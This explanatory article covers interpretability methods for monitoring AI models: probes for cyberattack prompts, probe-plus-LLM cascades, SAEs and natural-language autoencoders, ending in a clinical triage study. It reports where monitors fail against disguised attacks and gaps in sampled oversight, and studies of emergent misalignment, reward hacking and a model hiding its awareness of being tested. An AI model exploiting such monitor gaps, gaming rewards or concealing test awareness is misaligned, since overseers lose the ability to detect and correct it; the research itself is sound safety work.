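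Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained that way missed 1.34 percent of the long attacks and had an overall error of 2.38 percent, slightly lower than the selected probe's. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of Google's chips, and the workarounds made training 22 times as expensive.

The windows have no advantage when the test texts resemble the training texts. On public datasets of that kind, Kramár and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.983 for the attention probe, 0.979 for the windowed probe and 0.951 for plain logistic regression, all with the open model Gemma 2 9B. Portal messages are short, so the triage clinic would have little reason to use windows on them. Windows would be more useful if the assistant also read patients' charts, where one alarming line may sit among thousands of routine ones.

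### The overall error

The last column of the results table combines the errors on all nine kinds of test prompt into a weighted average:

overall error = Σ w(i) × error(i) / Σ w(i)

The published formula gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. Ordinary prompts make up nearly all real traffic, so even a low rate of false alarms on them affects many users. Kramár and colleagues consider an occasional false alarm on a security question acceptable.

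The published totals don't match this formula, but they do match if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2 percent and Flash's about 3.1 percent, so Flash has the lower error with either weight. Flash and Pro both have a lower overall error than every probe in the results, although Kramár and colleagues write at one point that one of their probes outperforms all the language models.

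An error of 2.64 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have an overall error of only 8.8 percent, using the weights that fit the published totals. The linear probe with a running average has an error of 8.63 percent, which is barely better than never raising an alarm.

For an operator, the separate error rates are more useful. Take again a million requests with 100 attacks, and suppose every request is short. The selected probe and Flash both missed 8.58 percent of short attacks, so each would catch about 91 of the 100. The probe would also raise about 7,000 false alarms and Flash about 3,000, so only about 1.3 percent of the probe's alarms and 3 percent of Flash's would be for real attacks. Real traffic might produce fewer false alarms, because the ordinary test prompts were all coding requests, which look more like cyberattacks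 than a request for a recipe does. Even so, neither detector is accurate enough to block users without a further check.

### Sending uncertain prompts to a language model

A cascade combines the two kinds of detector using two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those that score above the upper one trigger an alarm, and those in between go to a language model, which decides.

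As with sending labels to a nurse, the best thresholds depend on how harmful mistakes are and how expensive reviews are, and they don't have to be equally far from the probe's usual threshold. Kramár and colleagues start from a policy that sends every prompt to the language model, then save calls by letting the probe decide the prompts with the lowest and highest scores. At each step they choose the end of the scale where a saved call adds the least error. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

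An operator can also mix two policies to meet a budget. Suppose one pair of thresholds sends 4 percent of prompts to the language model and has an error of 2.4 percent, while another sends 8 percent and has an error of 2.0 percent. If the system picks either pair with equal chance for each prompt, it sends 6 percent of prompts and has an error of 2.2 percent on average.

In the tests, a cascade that ran the probe first and sent 8 percent of prompts on to Flash had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every budget, even though the calculation favored Pro by leaving out the cost of its reasoning tokens.

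The saving is well supported, but the cascade may be no more accurate than Flash alone, because the error bars are wide and most of them overlap. Some of the test sets are also very small. The percentages for harmless security conversations are consistent with a set of just 61, in which one extra false alarm raises the rate by 1.6 points. The choice among the best probes is uncertain too. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points, and when they resampled those runs, the selected probe beat a rival design found by an automated search only 51 percent of the time.

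Adding a second stage improves precision far more than slightly improving the probe. In the first example, the probe raised 10,094 alarms, 95 of them correct. Suppose a language model checks all of these alarms, also with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, and its errors are unrelated to the probe's. About 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests would still be flagged, so nearly half of the final alarms would be correct. The language model would process only 1 percent of the traffic.

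In practice the two detectors' mistakes will be related, because a harmless security question that resembles an attack can trigger a false alarm in both. Flash flagged 14 percent of the short harmless security questions in the tests, so the second stage would fail to correct many of the probe's false alarms on such questions. Prompts that the probe lets through also never reach the language model, so a better second stage would not catch an attack spread over several turns if the probe gave it a low score.

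### Probes in use

The work of Kramár and colleagues informed the probes for cyberattack requests that Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini. However, the error rates above all come from test sets, and performance on live traffic may differ. The results are least reassuring for people who deliberately try to avoid detection. The selected probe missed 2.4 percent of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7 percent for Flash, but it missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised, twice as many as Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against an attacker who adapts to the defense.

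OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring of its AI agents, ahead of a language model reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, the company tuned the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms as a result. This is sensible for a first layer because later layers can dismiss false alarms but can't catch cases that never reach them.

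To look for such cases, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes didn't flag. NDTV Profit adds that, because of the probes' sensitivity, OpenAI bypasses them for the training runs of its most advanced models and the internal use of its coding agent, sending that activity straight to the reviewer.

A random sample of unflagged requests can reveal that a probe misses a common problem, but it is unlikely to catch rare ones. In the example with a million requests, the probe leaves 989,906 unflagged, including five harmful ones. A 5 percent sample of these contains about 49,500 requests and, on average, 0.25 harmful ones. Most such samples would contain no harmful requests, so an operator could wrongly conclude that the probe misses nothing.

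Other companies use probes on customers' traffic. Booth mentions in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic has probes that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Staff at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, told Latent Space about their work for the Japanese retailer Rakuten, where probes detect personal data in production. Goodfire could not train these probes on real customer data. This restriction protects privacy but guarantees a distribution shift, so the operator of such a probe needs some other way to check it on real messages.

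Goodfire has also built probes for *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent gets a good score by a shortcut, such as copying an answer key, instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction found by subtracting average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. The internet texts that activate it most strongly include passages about computers designed to do well on speed tests and a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. This is some evidence that the direction represents gaming a test in general, not just features of the coding examples. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning.

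Reward hacking was common in Goodfire's setting. The company found it in 50 to 96 percent of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, using a broad definition that includes recalling a solution from memory. If half of all runs contain the behavior, a detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate is right in 99 percent of its alarms. That figure falls below 1 percent when only one request in 10,000 is harmful. A company that buys a probe because of its benchmark precision should therefore ask how common the behavior was in the benchmark.

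### Acting on an alarm

An alarm from the Gemini probe means that a prompt's activations resemble those for the attacks in the probe's training data. The person who wrote the prompt may be a criminal, a student, or an engineer testing an employer's systems, and all three might use the same words. The selected probe flagged 6.7 percent of the short harmless security questions and 11.5 percent of the harmless security conversations. An operator who automatically suspends accounts after an alarm will therefore suspend some security professionals. Asking the user about the purpose, or checking the account's other activity, gives information that the probe can't.

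These probes also read only the prompt, so an alarm doesn't show what the model would have answered. The model might have refused, or given general advice found in textbooks. To learn how much harm the alarms prevent, the operator has to examine the answers to a sample of flagged prompts. A probe that reads the answer as the model writes it could help, and Kramár and colleagues list this as future work.

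When a probe's score is below its threshold, that is informative only about the harm the probe was trained to detect. Suppose the clinic adds a probe for messages that mention suicide, and it works well. A parent then writes that a toddler has swallowed some of a grandparent's heart pills. The probe's score correctly stays below the threshold because the message doesn't mention suicide, even though it describes an emergency.

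## What do sparse autoencoders add?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for. It can also detect a known concept, as a probe does. Researchers have tested both uses, with quite different results.

### More concepts than neurons

SAEs are needed because models spread concepts over combinations of neurons (the numbers in an activation) instead of using one neuron per concept. Researchers found this when they looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, according to Astral Codex Ten. For example, neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". With thousands of neurons, a model could represent millions of concepts this way. This idea is known as *superposition*.

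Superposition can make activations ambiguous. If all three neurons are active, the text might be about a cat and a chair, or a chair and some bread. Superposition works only if few concepts are present at once, which is true of most text. For example, a message about chest pain is rarely also about tax law. SAEs rely on the same fact to separate the concepts.

### How an SAE works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which uses those strengths to rebuild the activation. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, write the two steps as

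z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is much longer than h, and the function f sets most of its entries to 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to minimize

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The penalty, weighted by λ, discourages the SAE from using many features at once.

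Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features: "chest pain" with direction (1, 0), "medication" with (0, 1) and "child" with (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions and no biases. For the activation (3, 4), the strengths before f are 3, 4 and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If the decoder used all three features at these strengths, it would produce (6, 8), twice the original activation. If it used only "child", at strength 5, it would produce exactly (3, 4).

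"Chest pain" at 3 and "medication" at 4 also add up to (3, 4), but they use two features instead of one, so the SAE uses the single feature. If the message was about chest pain and medication, the single-feature explanation is wrong even though the reconstruction is perfect.

The main variants of SAE differ in how they enforce sparsity.

- **ReLU with a magnitude penalty**, the original design, sets negative strengths to 0 and penalizes the sum of the rest. In the example, "child" costs 5 and the other pair costs 7.
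- **TopK** keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to 0. With k = 1, it keeps "child".
- **JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned threshold and penalizes the number of features above it. With all three thresholds at 4.5, only "child" survives.

TopK and JumpReLU treat faint activations differently. For the activation (1.8, 2.4), the feature strengths are 1.8, 2.4 and 3. TopK still keeps "child", while JumpReLU with the same thresholds keeps nothing, because each strength is below its threshold.

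### How features get their descriptions

In a trained SAE, feature 50,817 might have a strength of 12, but a nurse can't interpret that without a description of the feature. A language model usually writes this description from the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their version of this procedure in March 2025. They also show the describing model some weaker examples and some texts that don't activate the feature. They score the description by having a model use it to predict how strongly the feature responds to new texts, then computing the rank correlation between the predictions and the true strengths.

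A feature's description can fit the examples that activate it most strongly but not the rest. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 portal messages, and the 20 with the strongest activation all describe crushing chest pain. "Cardiac emergency" fits those 20, but the other 9,980 may include heartburn, panic attacks and muscles strained at the gym. A new message that activates the feature moderately probably resembles the 9,980.

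Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found misleading feature descriptions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. One feature separated Italian items from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature responded to "living room", as described, but mainly in English. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A clinic whose patients write in two languages could easily miss such a fault.

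Smith and colleagues point out that the average quality of the descriptions can also mislead. An autoencoder might have 99 features with excellent descriptions, each active on one token in 100,000, and one feature that nobody can interpret, active on 30 percent of tokens. The average score would be high, but the uninterpretable feature would account for over 99 percent of the activity an operator would see. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

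Meng and colleagues trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, without example texts. The best version's descriptions agreed with 56 percent of a strictly filtered, random set of existing descriptions. The existing descriptions came from example texts, so agreement doesn't prove that either description is right.

### Finding concepts nobody had listed

The best-known discovery made with an SAE concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

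Nothing in the training data explains why a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars should suggest robbing a bank. To investigate, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, then tested which ones changed the model's behavior when strengthened or weakened. After narrowing the set to ten, they worked out what each feature represented. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active in every misaligned model they examined.

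The researchers needed to know which test answers were bad, and used a grading model to score them, but they didn't need a theory of the cause. A probe would have required somebody to suspect a toxic persona and label examples of one. Even without the SAE, a person might have reached the same hypothesis by reading the models' reasoning, since some reasoning models trained to give bad answers wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona.

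Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early warning, because the toxic persona feature's activation sometimes rose before their tests of the model's answers detected misalignment. A clinic that fine-tuned an open model on its own notes could make the same comparison before release, but it would need an SAE for that model. A feature whose activation rises also isn't necessarily the cause of a problem.

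This approach also needs two closely related models, one of which behaves well. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, removed that requirement. They collected prompts to which a single model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and scored each feature for each answer by

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

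Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient, which describes how small changes in the activation would make the answer less likely. The first factor, with its minus sign, is large if moving the activation along d would make the answer more likely. The second is large if the activation already lies unusually far along d. A feature scores high only if both are true. Subtracting each feature's score for the good answer from its score for the bad answer identifies the features that favor the bad answer.

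They applied this to a model with emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs of answers, and to a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. To their surprise, the same feature ranked first in both cases. Of all the features they tested, it also had the strongest effect on both behaviors.

The texts that activated this feature most were long political arguments, but when the researchers strengthened it, the model wrote provocative and aggressive answers. An operator who looked up a description based only on those texts would have dismissed the feature as just representing a topic.

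These studies compare SAE features mostly with other SAE features, so they don't show whether a simpler method would have found the same causes. Researchers' expectations can also influence which causes are found. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks features by how much they shifted, then researchers choose among them by hand, favoring those whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, toxic content or deception. That step could exclude a cause with an innocent-sounding description, such as political argument. A search can also miss features whose activity falls. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks for these and reports that reactivating some of them makes a misaligned model behave better.

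SAEs can also reveal faults in a dataset. While building a set of harmful and harmless requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. A probe trained on that data might have learned to detect punctuation, much as the triage probe learned to detect length. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a period and human texts in a space.

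In that second case, an ordinary probe would have been enough. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation. SAEs still have a practical advantage where someone has already trained one and published the descriptions. As Smith and colleagues note, the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model in use, because the fault is in the data. A clinic that rents its model could examine its notes with an open model and a public SAE.

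### SAEs as detectors

To use an SAE as a detector, an operator trains a classifier on the strengths of a few features instead of the whole activation. In theory, this should help when data are poor, because a classifier given only the features for "chest pain" and "shortness of breath" can't learn thousands of accidental patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this theory on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they selected the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this SAE probe with five methods that used raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

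One experiment simulated a practitioner who has plenty of clean data, tries every method on each of 113 datasets, and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets. Including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

They then made the task harder in four ways, each with a parallel in triage.

| Difficulty | What they tested | Parallel in triage |
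|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | A new clinic has few labelled notes |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Urgent messages are rare |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Clinicians disagree |
| New kinds of text | 8 datasets with changes such as translation | Patients write in another language |

SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of the four settings. The comparison was narrower for wrong labels and new kinds of text, where a single SAE probe was compared only with logistic regression. A 5 percent share is also ten times the share of urgent messages in a portal where one message in 200 is urgent.

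An earlier Anthropic experiment found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent when they added an attention probe, which also uses the whole text, to the competing methods, so most of the apparent advantage had come from a weak comparison.

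Smith and colleagues focused on one task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a Gemma 2 chat model. The test set included jailbreaks absent from training and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as one that only asked the model to repeat the text in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC above 0.999 on this set.

Single SAE features did much worse. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data but was noticeably weaker on the new jailbreaks, where the team had expected SAEs to help. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

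This is partly because SAEs discard information. A linear probe trained on activations rebuilt by the SAE scored 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on the new set than one trained on the original activations. After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

### Replies from supporters

In the discussion below the DeepMind post, Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs work as intended. In Marks's view, it tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which might not be true even if the SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts.

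Another commenter added that an SAE probe is at a disadvantage because it uses a lossy copy of the information that a linear probe gets in full. The model may also represent harm differently from how the dataset labels it. A feature that matched the model's representation exactly would then get a mediocre score on the dataset, even though it would predict the model's behavior better than a feature that matched the labels.

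These objections are fair when SAEs are judged as a research tool, but they don't help an operator who wants to detect harmful requests. A member of the DeepMind team gave a similar reply, saying that people care about harmful intent and that the gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause.

Marks suggests a different use: a person reads the descriptions and switches off features that a classifier shouldn't rely on. Suppose nearly every urgent note in a clinic's training data comes from one hospital with its own letterhead. If the clinic has no more urgent notes from other hospitals, it can't teach a probe to ignore the letterhead by adding data, but it could switch off a letterhead feature. Marks and colleagues had earlier used this method to remove gender from a classifier of professions. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words later worked well on the same task, which weakens the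 example but not the general argument.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that the later ones made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues see more promise in *Matryoshka* SAEs, the newest of the eight. These SAEs reduce a fault called absorption, in which a general feature such as "chest pain" fails to activate whenever a narrower one such as "crushing chest pain" is active. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post to the 113-dataset study, leaves open the possibility that future SAEs may be useful where current ones have not been.

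### Different features from the same model

Two SAEs trained on the same model often learn substantially different features. In an earlier study of Llama 3 8B, two training runs that differed only in their random starting point shared about 30 percent of their features. If SAE features were the concepts a model really uses, both runs should have found roughly the same ones.

Nobody has a true list of a real model's features to check an SAE's features against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial data from features they had chosen. The SAEs recovered 9 percent of those features.

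In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan traced part of the instability to how activations are distributed in many language models. A few activation values are enormous, and most of the variation between activations lies along one direction. That direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

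This inflates the usual measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance it explains. Suppose the dominant direction holds 99 percent of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly, but misses 30 percent of everything else. The SAE then explains 99.7 percent in total. More generally, if the dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost exactly,

unexplained share outside the dominant direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

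For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the rest unexplained. The distinctions an operator cares about, such as whether a message mentions chest pain, are more likely to be in the rest.

The dominant direction also distorts rankings of which features matter. Suppose it is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 10 reconstructs the activation exactly. Two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 6.25, also reconstruct it exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions are equally good under TopK if k allows two features. With thousands of dimensions there are endless such combinations, and each training run may settle on a different one.

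Researchers measure a feature's importance by removing it from the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. Removing one feature of the pair leaves (5, −3.75) or (5, 3.75), where the second number should be 0, so such features look vital. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

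The table gives the percentage of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run.

| Model | TopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with magnitude penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 32 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 61 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90 | 75 | 95 |

The oldest design does best here because its magnitude penalty is lower for one feature at strength 10 than for two whose strengths total 12.5. The Gemma models, which many studies use, are much less affected.

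Delisle and Tan also propose a fix for TopK. They subtract the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 features then recurred. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34 percent for Qwen, but by less than 5 percent for the other models they tested.

The repair stabilizes only the top of the ranking. Even afterwards, just 44 to 68 percent of all features recurred. A clinic that wants to cite an SAE feature as the reason for a label should therefore train a second SAE and check that the feature reappears.

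### Turning activations into sentences

A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) replaces the list of feature strengths with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. The loss is the same squared error as for an SAE:

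loss = ‖h − reconstruction from the text‖²

The verbalizer writes nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

They used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's text mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The team could find this without first suspecting that the user's native language was involved. It led them to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

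NLAs also found signs that Opus 4.6 recognized when it was being tested without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA text suggested this awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The text suggested the same awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

The most direct comparison between NLAs and SAEs was an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the *reward model*, the system that scores answers during training. Among other things, the audited model added chocolate to recipes, and AI agents had to find out why. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not one for exploiting the reward model.

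However, the agents had some help, because the team read activations at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant concept. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 60-token portal message would take about 30,000 tokens. The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are right more often than details, and that claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true.

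### Do the sentences reveal more than the input?

Suppose a verbalizer takes the assistant's activations for the message about a tight chest and outputs, "The patient may be having a heart attack." Any good language model could write that from the message. We learn something about the assistant only if the sentence contains information that the message alone would not supply.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's processing of another prompt, without extra training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64 percent correctly on average and Patchscopes 38 percent. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 64 percent when given only the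 input text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave better results than either method.

So they built a test that could not be solved from the text alone. They trained a model on biographies of invented people, with invented countries, foods and games, and confirmed that it had learned them. They then tried both methods for reading these facts from the model's activations, using verbalizers that had not seen the biographies. Both scored zero on all six attributes.

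The final experiment reversed the roles, so that the verbalizer had the information about the invented people and the model it was reading did not. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. LIT scored 12 to 45 percent, depending on the attribute, because it was reporting information it already had. Patchscopes scored 24 to 50 percent, but it gets one attempt per layer, so lucky guesses may account for part of its score.

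Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but their finding affects how to interpret the audit. The verbalizer in the audit began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights held the same knowledge of reward-model flaws. What it wrote about those flaws may have come from the activation or from that knowledge. Either source is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but the verbalizer's output can explain to an operator why the assistant labelled one message "not urgent" only if it came from the activation.

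Two papers from October 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, criticize NLAs for identifying activations without explaining them. The second paper tests this with a scoring model that compares the true account of an activation with rival accounts. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same activation that had one to four false claims added. Guessing would give 50 percent.

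This is unsurprising given the training objective. A good reconstruction requires text that distinguishes one activation from others, and a paragraph can do that even if one of its details is wrong. If an NLA wrote that the assistant had noticed the chest pain and attributed it to anxiety, the nurse could check the first claim against the message but couldn't check the second that way.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims and extended the method to read several layers and tokens at once. They also found that an NLA can improve at some auditing tasks early in training and then get worse as training continues, so an operator should choose between versions by testing them on such tasks.

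## What happens when several methods are tried on the same model?

Most of the studies so far compare similar methods, such as one probe with another. But an operator with a week to investigate a faulty assistant can choose between editing the inputs, questioning the model, and examining its activations. Three projects from 2026 applied methods from several families to the same models. In all three, much of the useful evidence came from tests that needed only inputs and outputs.

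### Why the answer format changes triage accuracy

An earlier benchmark reported that a chatbot under-triaged 51.6 percent of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than clinicians did. The chatbot had to answer each case with a letter. In a follow-up on an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right in 0 to 24 percent of runs when they had to give a letter, and in every run when they could answer freely. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to give a letter.

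Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the cause inside three open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B). A model that has to give a letter might process the case differently, or it might process the case the same way and go wrong only when it converts the result into an answer.

The study used 60 short cases, each written both as a patient's message and as a structured note. Half the cases had two acceptable answers. The letter format added 50 to 60 tokens after the case to list four options: stay at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see one within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department (D). The free-text format had the same clinical text without the options. Two language models graded the free-text answers, which counted as right only if both graders accepted them.

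To check whether the models favored a position in the list, the researchers also ran every case with the options in each of the 23 other orders, for a total of 1,380 runs per model. The table gives accuracy on the patients' messages.

| Model | Letter, original order | Letter, other orders | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 76.3% | 71.7% |
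| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 75.4% | 68.3% |

Free text helped the smallest model and hurt the other two. The difference between the original letter format and free text is unlikely to be chance for either Gemma model (p = 0.031), but it could easily be chance for Qwen (p = 0.45). On the structured notes, all three differences were in the same direction, but none was significant.

When the options were reordered, the models repeated their original recommendation in 65 to 83 percent of runs but their original letter in only 21 to 23 percent, slightly less than the 25 percent expected by chance. This rules out a simple position bias, because a model that favored the second option would have kept answering B whatever B stood for.

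The order still affected Gemma 4B's answers, because changing it removed nearly the whole gap between letters and free text. The model got 14 cases right only in free text. In 13 of them, it chose the letter for "the next few weeks" when the patient needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The experiment doesn't show what about the original order caused the errors.

An assistant that told everyone to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would score 63.3 percent, because that advice was acceptable in 38 of the 60 cases. Gemma 4B scored below this baseline with letters in the original order, and only five cases above it in free text. It recommended the emergency department in only 2 of its 1,380 reordered runs, although that was acceptable in 28 of the 60 cases. The emergency department was the only acceptable answer in four cases, and the model missed all four in both formats, so changing the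 answer format would not make it safe for triage.

Free text also allows answers that no single letter can express. In four cases, Gemma 12B made its advice depend on a missing fact, for example recommending the emergency department if the patient's blood pressure was above 180/120 and a clinic visit if it was lower. A clinician judged three of the four answers appropriate.

### What the internal methods added

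The researchers next trained probes on the strengths of SAE features to predict whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. They used either each feature's highest strength anywhere in the case or its strength at the last token before the answer. Each cell gives the AUROC for the letter format, then for free text.

| Model | Anywhere in the case | Last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
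| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954, 0.962 | 0.871, 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.836, 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999, 1.000 | 0.525, 0.485 |

The nearly equal scores in the middle column reflect the study's design, which guaranteed that the models would process the case in almost the same way in both formats. The options came after the case, and activations depend only on the text so far, so the activations for the case were the same in both formats, apart from rounding and small differences in how the text splits into tokens. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for some of the similarity in their results.

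Testing whether the prospect of a letter answer changes how a model processes a case would require putting the answer options before the case. In one experiment, a probe on Gemma 4B predicted which answers would change between right and wrong when the answer format changed. With the original prompt layout, its AUROC was about 0.78 for the change from letters to free text. Moving the instructions to the front made some of these changes easier to predict and others harder. The prediction therefore depends partly on the prompt's layout, but this doesn't show that the model processed the case differently.

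At the last token the probes did worse, significantly so for Gemma 12B and Qwen. But the scores fell in both formats, so the drop can't explain why the formats lead to different answers. It also doesn't mean that the models had lost the information, because Qwen chose the right letter in 75 percent of cases even though its probe was no better than guessing at this token. Later layers can still draw on the activations for the case, and the SAE may have discarded the relevant signal. The SAE's reconstructions were off by about 34 percent for Qwen, compared with 14 percent for Gemma.

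The scores close to 1.0 may also be too high. The researchers tested each case with a probe trained on the other 59. The correct answers for cases E1 to E27 match those for F1 to F27 one by one, and the answers for two smaller groups of three match in the same way. If each matching pair is two versions of the same scenario, every probe was trained on a near-copy of its test case. The control was a probe trained on shuffled labels, which is a weaker check than a comparison with a word-count classifier.

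The SAE analysis used three features per layer that responded to medical text and rarely to anything else. These features detect medical content in general, not urgency. They were most active within the case in at least 98 percent of instances, and inactive at the last token in all 60 cases for every model. A natural-language autoencoder gave a similar result for Gemma 12B. Its descriptions were mainly about medicine at the end of the case and mainly about the quiz format at the last token.

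The researchers then estimated how much each active feature at the last token pushed the model toward each letter:

contribution of feature f to letter L = strength of f × (direction of f · output direction of L)

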